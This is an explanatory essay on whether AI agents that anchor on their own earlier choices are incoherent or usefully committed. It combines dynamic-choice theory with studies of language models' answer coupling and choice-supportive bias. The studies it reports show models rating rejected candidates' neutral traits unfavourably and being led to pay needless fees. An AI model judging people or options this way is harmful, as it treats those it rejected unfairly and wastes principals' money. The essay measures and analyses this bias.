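# Self-anchoring in AI agents: incoherence or useful commitment?

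## What it means for an agent to anchor on its own choices

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, checking the result of each before choosing the next. An agent self-anchors when its earlier choices change its later ones even though the options and the relevant information stay the same. Most of the vocabulary for judging whether this is a fault comes from the theory of dynamic choice, in which philosophers and economists study how choices in a series fit together.

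Suppose a company lets an agent buy its office supplies. Two suppliers, Northgate and Southgate, offer printer paper of the same quality at the same price and with the same delivery time. The agent picks Northgate. A week later it needs network cables, which are unrelated to the paper order, and the two offers are again equal. It picks Northgate again, and goes on to buy cleaning fluid and desk lamps there too. Nobody told the agent to stay with one supplier, Northgate gives no discount to returning customers, and the paper has not arrived yet, so the agent knows no more about either firm than it did at the start.

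### The test is a comparison

The run of orders alone does not show that the agent has anchored on itself, because language models have standing biases that could produce the same pattern. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that models lean slightly towards whichever of two propositions is listed second, and that they lean towards "no" on plain yes/no questions in every combination of model and language it covered. If Northgate happened to come second on every order form, a strong enough bias towards the second option would send it every order, whatever its paper was like.

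So the definition has to compare two histories. Take one decision, with menu M and relevant information I, and let h and h′ be two records that differ only in what the agent chose earlier. The agent anchors on itself at this decision if, for some option x,

P(x | M, I, h) ≠ P(x | M, I, h′).

Suppose the agent buys its cables from Northgate in 80 runs out of 100 when the log lists a paper purchase from Northgate, and in 35 out of 100 when the log lists one from Southgate. The 45-point gap is the effect of the logged purchase. A habit of choosing the second item on the list would affect both sets of runs, so it could not explain the gap by itself.

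If an experimenter gets the two histories by sorting ordinary runs by the agent's first choice, whatever influenced that choice (a phrase in the prompt, say) might also influence the second. The cleaner method is to write the first choice into the record by hand, as Armstrong (2026) did in *Written Once, Read Differently*, using pairs of conversations that differ only in the model's own forced Yes or No. The drawback is that the agent never made the recorded choice, though this may not matter much for a language model that has access to its past only through the text in front of it.

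### Four things that resemble it

Learning from results is the most ordinary of them. If the Northgate paper had arrived early and undamaged, buying cables there would have been a sensible use of evidence, and the two histories would no longer contain the same information. A harder case is an agent that finds its earlier pick in the log without the reason for it. The agent may reasonably treat the pick as weak evidence that there was a reason. An experimenter has to remove that evidence, for instance by adding a note that the offers were equal and the pick was arbitrary.

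Real switching costs change the value of the options. If opening an account with Southgate costs forty dollars in paperwork, Southgate's offer is forty dollars worse, and an agent that stays with Northgate for that reason is counting a future cost. It would make the same choice with no memory of the first order, seeing only the present prices and fees.

Self-anchoring is harder to distinguish from following a plan made in advance. If a manager had told the agent to use Northgate all quarter to keep the invoices simple, the agent would stay because of the plan, and changing the logged picks should not change its choice. But the plan might instead be to stay with whichever supplier wins the first order. Then the first pick does affect later ones, but because of the plan. If deleting the plan removes the effect, the agent was following the plan; if the effect remains, something else is causing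 it. In both cases the choice is history-dependent, meaning it depends on how the agent reached a decision point as well as on what is available there. In the supplier example, no plan covered the cables.

The word "anchoring" comes from an effect in which a number supplied by someone else pulls an estimate towards itself. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) counted the items on which a low number pulled a model's estimate down and a high number pulled it up. With nine answer options, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, showed both shifts on 93% of items, and its instruction-tuned version on 66%. With only two options, the figures fell to 27% and 2%. An anchor's effect can therefore go undetected when there are few options, such as when an agent chooses between two suppliers. In self-anchoring, the pull comes from the agent's own past choices, and an agent might be prone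 to either effect without the other.

Research on supplied numbers offers a way to separate an anchor's pull from the information it carries. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses an index that divides the difference between the logarithms of two estimates, one made after a high anchor and one after a low anchor, by the difference between the logarithms of the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimate moved in full proportion to it. The experimenters compute the index separately for anchors framed as irrelevant and anchors framed as informative. Self-anchoring corresponds to the irrelevant kind, since it is the pull an earlier choice still has when it carries no new information.

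### The vocabulary of dynamic choice

An agent prefers one option to another when it judges the first more choice-worthy, as with a box of paper at $40 over the same box at $41. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that most philosophers understand preference this way, as a judgement that explains choice. Some economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose. On their reading, an agent that keeps buying from Northgate has come to prefer Northgate, and there is little more to ask. Asking whether self-anchoring is rational only makes sense on the first reading, where an agent's choices can be checked against a ranking behind them, and we can only assume that language models have such a ranking.

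An agent is indifferent between two options when it ranks each at least as high as the other, as it might with two boxes of paper from one pallet. Taking a cent off the price of either box would make the agent prefer that box. When preferences are incomplete, a small improvement may not decide the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, who ranks neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course above the other. Adding a seventh day at the beach makes the holiday better but still does not put it above the course, so the two were never equal. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls this relation a preferential gap. An agent has a gap only if it has compared the options and ranked neither at least as high as the other, not if it has yet to compare them. In the supplier case, the agent began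 indifferent, but it might have a gap if Northgate delivered faster and Southgate treated its workers better.

Expected utility extends preferences to uncertain options. The expected utility of an option X is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o).

Let a holiday in Amsterdam have utility 0 and one in Cardiff utility 1. If a traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has utility 3/4. Expected utility theory holds that rational preferences follow such sums. For options with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms suffice to derive it:

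- Completeness rules out gaps.
- Transitivity requires an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, to rank A at least as high as C.
- Independence requires that an agent's ranking of two options survive when it mixes each, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect.
- Continuity says, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it outweighs everything else.

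A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's opening example, a new professor prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. He starts with A and pays a dean $20 each time to switch to C, then to B, then back to A, so he ends up with his original contract and $60 less. Gustafsson insists that this works as an argument about rationality only if the agent knows the whole series of offers beforehand, because otherwise the exploiter may just be better informed.

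A plan is dominated if the agent could have followed another plan whose result it prefers. An agent can follow a dominated plan even when nobody is exploiting it. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Abraham sets out to sacrifice Isaac and turns back at the foot of the mountain. He would have done better never to set out, because the journey has already damaged his son's trust. Yet each of his two choices may look defensible at the time if he cannot rank obeying God against saving Isaac.

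Separability requires a choice to depend only on what can still happen, not on the past or on outcomes that are no longer possible. Someone who has paid for a concert ticket but would now rather stay at home should stay at home, since the money is gone either way. Self-anchoring breaks this requirement almost by definition. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a narrower version, in which the options that are rational at a decision point depend only on the parts of the decision problem that the agent can still reach. This version allows an agent to use its history to choose between two options that are both rational. It would conflict with the claim that rationality requires the agent to follow its history.

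It is hard to say what counts as the same option. Someone could say that "Northgate again" and "Northgate for the first time" are different outcomes, that the agent happens to care about the difference, and that only the label has therefore stayed fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory notes that, with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any sequence of choices becomes consistent with expected utility theory. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This prevents arbitrary redescription, but it means that calling two options the same requires a judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about. Much of the disagreement over self-anchoring is about that judgement.

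### Three ways through one decision tree

A decision tree sets out choices in order, with a branch for each option. The standard simple example is Ulysses sailing past the island of the Sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay.

```
Start
 ├─ tied to the mast ──> home, with some humiliation
 └─ sail unbound ──> the island
                      ├─ stay ─────> life with the Sirens
                      └─ sail on ──> home, no humiliation
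```

Before he leaves, Ulysses most wants to get home without humiliation. Getting home tied to the mast comes next, and staying on the island comes last.

Myopic choice takes the best-looking option now without foreseeing one's later choices. A myopic Ulysses sails unbound, because the best result lies on that branch, then hears the song and stays. (Gustafsson keeps the word "myopic" for an agent that treats each choice as the only one it will ever make, and calls an agent "naive" if it sets out on the best plan without checking whether it will carry the plan through. Neither looks ahead to its own later choices, and here that is the fault that matters.)

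Sophisticated choice works backwards from the end of the decision tree. Ulysses predicts that he will stay if he reaches the island untied, so he rules out the branch where he arrives untied and sails on. He then compares being tied to the mast with life with the Sirens, and chooses the mast. This is the best result he can expect of himself, though sailing on without being tied would have been better.

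A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the outset and carries it out because it chose that plan. A resolute Ulysses decides to sail past the Sirens without being tied to the mast, and does so. One objection is that by the time he hears their song he wants to stay, and it is not clear what it would mean to choose against everything one wants at the time. The song changes what Ulysses wants, though, whereas defenders of resolute choice mostly have in mind agents whose preferences stay the same but violate the independence axiom. For these agents, Rabinowicz (2020) favours "wise choice" in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*. Unlike sophisticated choice, wise choice does not assume separability over time.

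Of these agents, only the resolute one gives its own earlier decision any weight at the island. Two sailors there with the same wishes and options may act differently if one resolved to sail on and the other arrived without a plan. The self-anchoring buyer resembles the first sailor, except that it never resolved anything. A milder form of resoluteness, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Conservative Approach, is closer to the supplier case. An agent that takes this approach follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it, so it would never abandon a planned supplier for an equal one.

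### A rule for illustration

A toy rule simplifies the later arguments. The agent assigns each option x a value u(x), adds a bonus s > 0 to the option it chose last time, and takes the option with the highest total.

If both suppliers are worth 10 and s is 1, the first order is a toss-up, but after it the agent scores the supplier it chose at 11 and the other at 10. An agent that chose Northgate stays with Northgate if Southgate's offer improves to 10.5 and switches if it improves to 11.5. The bonus is therefore the largest improvement the agent will pass up to repeat its earlier choice. Swapping the history changes the choice exactly when the two values differ by less than s, so under this rule self-anchoring affects only ties and near-ties, or only ties if s is very small.

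The rule also works for real language models, which choose probabilistically. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model that must state its choice in a single token exactly follows the conditional logit model from economics, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its score. If two suppliers are equally good and the last one chosen gets a bonus of s, the chance of repeating the choice is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is about 73% for s = 1 and 88% for s = 2. The log-odds of choosing Northgate over Southgate are u(N) − u(S) + s after a Northgate order and u(N) − u(S) − s after a Southgate order. The difference is 2s regardless of what the suppliers are worth, so comparing the two histories would measure the bonus directly. "Utility" here means only whatever raises a token's score, which can include a habit of favoring a certain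 position in a list.

The rule is an illustration, not a finding about any model. A real agent's pull towards its past choices might grow with each repetition, fade with time, or vanish when the stakes rise. The rule keeps s outside u because part of the dispute is whether an agent may count its own past among the things it values.

That dispute has three main positions. The first is that self-anchoring is incoherent, because a past choice is a sunk cost and an agent that gives it weight can end up with an option it ranks below one it could have had. The second, which draws on the work of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen on plans, is that self-anchoring can be a form of commitment, because an agent that sticks to its decisions may do better over time than one that reopens every question. The third is that an agent may let its past choices decide between options it does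 not rank, but may never let them override a preference it has.

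## How a language model's earlier answer changes its next one

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

A language model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Each new token therefore depends on what the model has already written as well as what the user wrote.

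This text may also be the model's only record of its choice, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change during a conversation. If someone deletes the line about the Northgate order, the office-supplies agent has no record of the choice. Some agents keep notes in a separate file, but the notes affect a choice only when the agent reads them.

A model's past choice probably influences its next one because models learn by predicting how texts continue, and the later parts of a text usually fit the earlier parts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suggest this explanation for a related effect, in which models that see their own mistakes go on to make more. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then named words turn by turn and asked for a running total. They also rewrote the models'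 past replies so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not make the next sum harder.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose. It dropped somewhat even when the history had no errors, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the length of the text, but errors lowered it further. Larger models were no less prone to this further drop, while models that reason at length before answering did not show it.

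Every version used the same dictionary and instructions, so this is close to the comparison of histories that defines self-anchoring, although an addition error is not a choice between options. The planted errors also need not resemble the model's own. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers drawn at random from the possible ones lowered accuracy too, and lowered it further as their number grew. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) tests whether a speech model's last label for a speaker's emotion changes how it interprets identical audio, and describes conditioning on one's own output as a classical source of accumulating error in machine learning.

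### One inserted word

Armstrong isolates the effect of a single answer. The experiment uses 120 entities (activities, foods, animals and social groups) and six yes/no questions about each, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Taking every pair of questions in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in all. For each pair, Armstrong inserts a Yes or No answer to the first question and measures how likely the model is to answer Yes to the second.

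The 22 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and range from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen are instruction-tuned: their developers trained them further to follow instructions and answer as assistants. The other three are base models, which did not get this extra training.

Armstrong calls the size of the effect the coupling:

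κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No), where ℓ = ln [P(Yes) / P(No)].

Suppose we ask a model whether chess is a sport, and then whether it is physically demanding. The model says Yes to the second question with probability 80% if it said Yes to the first, and 50% if it said No. The log-odds of the second Yes are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 after a Yes and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 after a No, so the coupling is the difference, 1.39. A negative coupling would mean that the first Yes made a second Yes less likely.

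On average, changing the first answer moved the probability that the second answer was Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

The coupling reliably measures which way an earlier answer pushes the scores, but it is a poor guide to how often the next answer flips. A model whose probability of Yes rises from 99.3% to 99.9% has a coupling of nearly 2, more than in the chess example, but it would say Yes almost every time in both cases. Such near-certainty is common. In about two thirds of the pairs, the tuned models gave their answer to the second question with at least 99% probability when asked it alone. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports the same problem in a model that Armstrong also tested, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Its answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of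 18 pairs of questions under direct questioning, and for 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent. Kang concludes that token probabilities should not be used in place of the spread of answers in a survey until someone has checked that the probabilities are spread across more than one answer.

The first answer may also carry information relevant to the second. Armstrong's main prompt has the model answer an opinion survey as "a randomly selected adult". An adult who thinks most politicians are honest probably also thinks them trustworthy, so a model playing that adult has good reason to use its first answer when giving its second. By the definition in the last section, that would be inference from evidence, not self-anchoring. Armstrong also ran six of the models under a plain assistant prompt, where this explanation is weaker, and they still showed coupling in both directions.

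### The trace an answer leaves

Inside the model, each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Armstrong takes this list at the answer token when the answer is Yes, subtracts the list when the answer is No, and calls the result the question's commitment direction. Despite its name, the direction measures only the difference that one word makes and doesn't show that the model has committed to anything.

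The directions do predict behaviour, though. The more similar two questions' directions are, the more positive their coupling tends to be. Across the 22 models, the rank correlation ranges from 0.43 to 0.85 on entities that weren't used to choose the layer. It falls to between 0.27 and 0.68 when Armstrong controls for how similar the questions' wording is and how similar the model's states were before it answered.

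Armstrong then averages the directions into one per model and removes it across a band of layers, by replacing the part of each state that lies along the shared direction with its average value on ordinary text. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the tuned models. So answers about chess, tomatoes and politicians all affect later answers through much the same internal signal.

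Removing the direction has side effects. It raised Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, about 15-fold on ordinary text. Leaving the first token of the text untouched limited the increase to 10% in that model and to 1.3% or less in the other 18 tuned models. Even then, three small Qwen models changed between 22% and 40% of their answers to questions asked with no earlier answer in view. The direction evidently carries some of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no, as well as its response to its own last answer.

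### How size, tuning and prompt change the reading

Models differ considerably in how they use this signal. In the three smallest tuned models and in the base models, ten attention heads (components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones) account for all of the coupling. At 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten account for only 28% to 40% of it.

Instruction tuning changes the direction of the signal's effect on the next answer. To measure this, Armstrong moves a model's state a fixed step towards the Yes side and records whether the odds of Yes on the next question rise or fall. In the table, a question "reads negatively" if the odds fall.

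| Model | Pairs with positive coupling, base → tuned | Questions that read negatively, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93% → 48% | 0% → 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% → 52% | 0% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% → 44% | 21% → 43% |

The change was in the same direction in all three pairs of models, and the wider set of tuned models is consistent with it. In 15 of those 19 models, fewer than half of the pairs had positive coupling, so a first Yes more often pushed the second answer towards No. But three pairs of models is a small number, and the 14% for Qwen3-4B varied widely from one sample of entities to another.

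Some of that is sensible, since chess is perhaps less likely to be mainly a hobby if it is a sport. Self-anchoring requires only that the earlier choice affect the later one, so it can also make repetition less likely. In the toy rule from the last section, the bonus s could be negative, and the agent would then avoid the supplier it used last. Armstrong's results give no reason to assume that s is always positive.

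The system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation, can matter as much as training. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 12% of pairs had positive coupling when the model played a survey respondent and 81% when the prompt called it a helpful assistant. The ten heads that carried the effect under the first prompt had the opposite effect under the second. None of the other five models Armstrong compared this way shifted by more than 18 percentage points, so a full reversal may be unusual. Still, a tendency measured under one prompt may not hold when the same model is given a different role.

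### Thinking better of what one chose

People often remember what they chose as better than it was, and what they rejected as worse. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, adapted two kinds of test for this bias.

The first experiment tests memory. Each of 17 models chose one option from each of five pairs, with ten features listed for each option, such as "very comfortable seats" or "unidentified rattling sound". It then had to match each feature to its option, which it could do by looking back at the descriptions in the conversation. Most models still placed good features more accurately when those features belonged to options the model had chosen. The GPT models leaned towards their chosen options for bad features too, which looks more like a habit of naming whatever they had picked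 than self-justification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias, and larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones in the same family.

The second test does not require recall. One agent chooses between two candidates, each randomly assigned three good, three bad and three neutral traits. A second agent is told the decision and interprets the neutral traits, and GPT-4o scores its interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). All 19 models in this test interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably, and most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably. The same pattern appeared in four other settings, including healthcare and public policy.

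The interpreting agent in this test did not make the decision. It reads only that a candidate "was chosen", and it could reasonably infer from this that the candidate was good. Zhuang and colleagues therefore changed the wording to "was chosen by you". The average score for the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and the score for the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3. Apparent ownership seems to add to the effect of knowing which candidate was chosen, but how much is uncertain because scores for the chosen candidate varied widely under the original wording. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a similar result, in which a model's pull towards a visible first answer disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model.

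The researchers gave the same task to 284 people, most of whom held or were studying for a degree. The participants averaged 2.11 for the candidate they had chosen and −2.17 for the other, a wider gap than many of the models showed.

These tests measure appraisal, which changes the value u in the toy rule, not the bonus s. If buying from Northgate leads the agent to rate Northgate's neutral features more highly, its u for Northgate goes up. It will then choose Northgate again because it rates Northgate more highly, so its choices will agree with its ratings at every step. It is harder to say whether this agent ever acts against its own preferences than it is for an agent that keeps the same ratings and sticks with its old supplier anyway.

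### Attempts to train the bias away

A fairly small amount of training seems to reduce choice-supportive bias. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, fine-tuned four models on 2,500 examples. In 2,000 of these, the task was to assess the same feature twice, once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. The other 500 trained the models to pay attention to the stated facts. Bias fell by an average of 81.5% on the memory test and 94.3% on the evaluation test across the four models. In GPT-4o-mini, the gap between scores for chosen and rejected options shrank from 4.30 to 0.23. Scores on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, stayed about the same.

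Training on the 2,000 paired examples alone reduced evaluation bias by 88% on average but increased memory bias by about a fifth. Without training, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated evaluation bias in two models and reduced memory bias in three, but in Qwen3-235B it raised the average memory gap (the difference in accuracy between chosen and rejected options) from 0.04 to 0.22.

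The problem also occurs in DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons by default. Before any fine-tuning, its gap on the evaluation test was 5.37 points, larger than GPT-4o-mini's. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that earlier arithmetic mistakes don't affect reasoning models' later answers. Perhaps reasoning helps most when there is a right answer to recompute, and there is no right interpretation of a neutral trait.

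The training examples closely resemble the tests, with invented options and neatly listed features, so the reductions may be smaller in ordinary use. *Pigeonholing* addresses a different fault with a related remedy, reinforcement learning with planted errors, and reports that it makes models much more robust to wrong answers in their context, but not to every kind of contamination. It is also unclear how much of the effect developers should remove. Armstrong notes that removing it might harm performance on tasks that require consistency from turn to turn, but did not measure this.

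### Shifts in stated confidence

The term "self-anchoring" already has a narrower use in this literature. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) uses it for changes in a model's stated confidence as the model builds on its own replies. Harshavardhan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 questions, followed each question with four neutral requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", and compared stated confidence at the fifth turn with the first. In a control condition, the models answered the same question five times in separate conversations. Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions, but cost limited the multi-turn condition to 15 per model.

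The main prediction, that confidence would rise, failed. Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points, a statistically significant drop that came almost entirely from the five open-ended questions, where it fell by 9.4 points. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1, but neither change was significant. On factual questions, every model's stated confidence started near 100% and did not change.

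Harshavardhan also argues that self-anchoring prevents an improvement in calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. In the control condition, Gemini's error dropped from 0.327 on the first run to 0.005 on the second. Harshavardhan reports that it stayed flat at about 0.333 in the long conversations, but the turn-by-turn figures were 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333. The larger problem is that the control's five runs were separate conversations, so the model could not have known on the second run that there had been a first. The drop between those runs therefore cannot be learning, and it more likely comes from how the study scored the answers. The remaining evidence is a drop in one model's confidence on five questions, which is weak evidence that models anchor on themselves in this sense.

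### Answers that nothing depends on

Armstrong's experiment often inserts answers that the model would not have given. Every pair of questions runs in both orders, so the first questions are as one-sided as the second. As a result, in about two thirds of the pairs, the tuned models would give one of the two inserted answers less than 1% of the time. Some of the negative coupling could be a reaction to a reply that the model would reject. An agent that picks between two equal suppliers is in a different position, since it might well have made either pick.

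The models in Zhuang and colleagues' memory test made their own choices, but those choices cost no money and made no later option better or worse. The running-total task lasts for a hundred turns, about as long as a real agent's work, but gives the model nothing to decide. A money pump requires a series of choices in which each one changes what the agent holds and what it can still get, and none of these designs includes such a series.

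## The case that self-anchoring is incoherence

The experiments described so far cost the models nothing. The philosophical case against self-anchoring is about choices that do cost something, and it has three premises:

1. An earlier choice that changes neither the options nor what the agent knows about them gives the agent no reason to choose one way or the other.
2. An agent that responds to such a choice anyway can end up with a result it ranks below another it could have had.
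3. A rational agent avoids policies that can leave it worse off in this way.

If all three are true, self-anchoring is irrational by the agent's own standards, because its choices don't fit its own ranking. This objection doesn't assume anything about what the agent should want.

### Hammond's consequentialism

The economist Peter Hammond made the best-known formal statement of the idea that past choices give no reason to act. He calls it consequentialism, though it is narrower than the moral theory of the same name. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* describes it as the assumption that a person evaluates an act only by its possible consequences.

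Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, starts from decision trees whose branches each end in a consequence. A "behaviour norm" β(T, n) lists the acceptable options at decision point n of tree T. The norm must cover every logically possible finite tree. It must also give the same advice at a decision point whether or not anything came before it:

β(T, n) = β(T(n), n),

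where T(n) is the part of the tree that still lies ahead at n. Finally, only consequences may matter, so two trees that make the same consequences available must lead to the same ones.

The toy rule, under which an agent adds a bonus s to the option it chose last, violates the condition in the formula. If A is worth 10, B is worth 11.5 and s is 2, an agent that has already chosen A scores it at 12 and keeps it. With no history, the same agent would choose B.

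In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) posted a plain-language summary of Hammond's 1988 proof. Claude Opus 5 wrote the summary, and Grilo reports that Hammond called it very good. According to the summary, behaviour that meets the three requirements can always be described as following preferences that are complete and transitive and that satisfy independence. Adding a continuity condition gives expected utility. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that the result is about how we can describe an agent's behaviour, not how the agent should deliberate.

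Hammond's premise is less secure than his proof. Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, quotes Hammond's remark that valuing acts by their consequences is an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of decision theory. But McClennen (1990), in *Consequentialist constructions*, argues that Hammond applies this hypothesis in a way that commits him to a framework much like McClennen's own four conditions, one of which is separability. Someone can agree that acts should be valued by their consequences and still deny that an agent must choose as if its life began at the present decision.

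Hammond answers that decision makers can usually change their minds. If they don't follow expected utility, they risk revising a plan although nothing unforeseen has happened. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022), he bases the theory on avoiding mistakes of this kind. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems small. Then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond uses "regrettable" to mean a result that the agent could have recognised beforehand as a mistake, which excludes bad luck and the mere feeling of regret. His argument is probably the best support for the third premise, since a dominated plan is a mistake that the agent could have recognised beforehand.

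Bass, in *Sunk Costs*, challenges the rule that one should never count sunk costs, arguing that if it is always irrational to treat a past cost as a reason, then some common and uncontroversial practices are also irrational, and that there is no satisfactory way to separate the two. A defender of the rule can concede that past costs are sometimes reasons and still say that an arbitrary choice between two equal suppliers gives no reason to stay with the one chosen.

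### Paying to keep an equal option

Suppose that A and B are worth 10 each, the bonus s is 2, and the agent has chosen A. It can now pay 1 to keep A or swap to B for nothing. Keeping A scores 10 + 2 − 1 = 11 and B scores 10, so the agent pays. If the offer is repeated, the agent pays again, because the first fee is gone either way and A still has the bonus. After five rounds the agent has paid 5 to keep A, when it could have had B, which it ranks equal to A, for nothing.

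This agent considers only the current offer, whereas the pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments* have to work on agents that know the whole series. Suppose instead that the agent knows five offers are coming, predicts its own replies correctly, and still adds the bonus to the option it chose last. It will pay at the first offer only if it expects to pay no more than 2 in total fees, because the bonus has to cover them all. Foresight therefore caps the loss at s for any series the agent knows about, however long.

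The agent can still lose 1 on a single offer, and that is enough for the argument. It takes A minus 1 even though, by its own values, A minus 1 is worse than B. More rounds only increase the loss.

The example also falls slightly short of the standard for exploitation in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where an agent pays for something it could have kept by refusing every offer, because A was never free in the example. A negative bonus, which makes the agent avoid its last choice, does meet the standard. Suppose s is −2 and each swap costs 1. An agent that has A scores A at 8 and B at 9, so it pays 1 to switch to B. It then scores B at 8 and A at 9, so it pays 1 to switch back. It ends up with A and 2 less than if it had refused both offers.

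This case is worth keeping in view for language models, since Armstrong's yes/no experiments found pulls in both directions.

### A bonus that stops a cycle

The same bonus can protect an agent whose preferences run in a circle, like those of the professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. No fixed set of values can represent circular preferences, so the rule has to compare options in pairs. Suppose each swap, from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, looks like a gain of 1 and costs 0.5. Without a bonus, the agent sees a net gain of 0.5 every time and never stops trading. Every three swaps bring it back to A with 1.5 less. With a bonus of s = 2, staying put looks 1.5 better than swapping, so the agent stops.

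The agent then also turns down a free offer that really is better by 1.5. The bonus applies to good and bad offers alike because it depends only on which option the agent chose last.

A smaller bonus would do less damage. With s = 1, the agent would refuse every swap in this cycle, however small the fee, and still accept the improvement of 1.5. But to resist a cycle in which each swap looked like a gain of 3, the agent would need a bonus of about 3, and it would then miss every genuine improvement smaller than that. A fixed bonus protects the agent only against cycles with small enough steps.

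A missed improvement is arguably less serious than a fee. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers an endless series of trades that each pay the agent a little more. The agent can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it never stops, it has to return everything and pay extra. Wherever it stops, it gives up a sure gain, even if its preferences are faultless. So giving up a sure gain doesn't by itself prove that an agent is irrational, whereas paying for something it could have kept for free might. But the endless series has no best stopping point, while the agent with a bonus of 2 has only two options and refuses the better one.

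### Agents that see the offers coming

Foresight alone defeats the ordinary version of the professor's pump. He knows that if he swaps A for C and then C for B, he'll then pay to get A back. He would rather have C than A minus a fee, so he makes the first swap and refuses the second.

The dean can get round this by asking for money at the start. He first offers to leave the professor alone with contract A for a small fee. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B. If he refuses that too, the dean will offer to swap A for C. The professor knows he would accept this last offer, so at the second he would be choosing between B now and C later, and he would take B. At the first offer, he is therefore choosing between keeping A for a fee and ending up with B. He prefers A even after the fee, so he pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

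An earlier money pump against agents with foresight relied on the assumption that an agent would keep trusting its own rationality even after acting irrationally. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid that assumption by using decision problems that always end once the agent makes the recommended move, as this one does when the agent pays the dean.

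A professor with a bonus of 2 avoids even this money pump. At the last offer, C looks better than A by only 1, so he would keep A. Knowing this, he has no reason to accept B at the second offer or to pay the dean at the first. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this kind of escape, arguing that having made a decision is not itself a reason to stand by it. But some self-anchoring may still be better than none for an agent that already has circular preferences.

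A seller can also exploit the agent's foresight about its own bonus. Suppose the agent can either sign up for A today and swap to B for free tomorrow, when B will be worth 11.5, or pay 1 today to reserve B. It has made no earlier choice, and only what it has tomorrow matters.

```
Today
 ├─ pay 1 to reserve B ──> B minus 1, worth 10.5
 └─ sign up for A ───────> tomorrow
                            ├─ keep A ─────> worth 10
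                            └─ swap to B ──> worth 11.5
```

The agent predicts that after signing up for A it will score A at 12 and refuse to swap. Signing up is therefore worth 10 to it, and reserving B is worth 10.5, so it reserves B and pays a fee of 1 for something it could have had for nothing. The seller hasn't deceived it or withheld information, and the agent pays only to guard against its own next choice.

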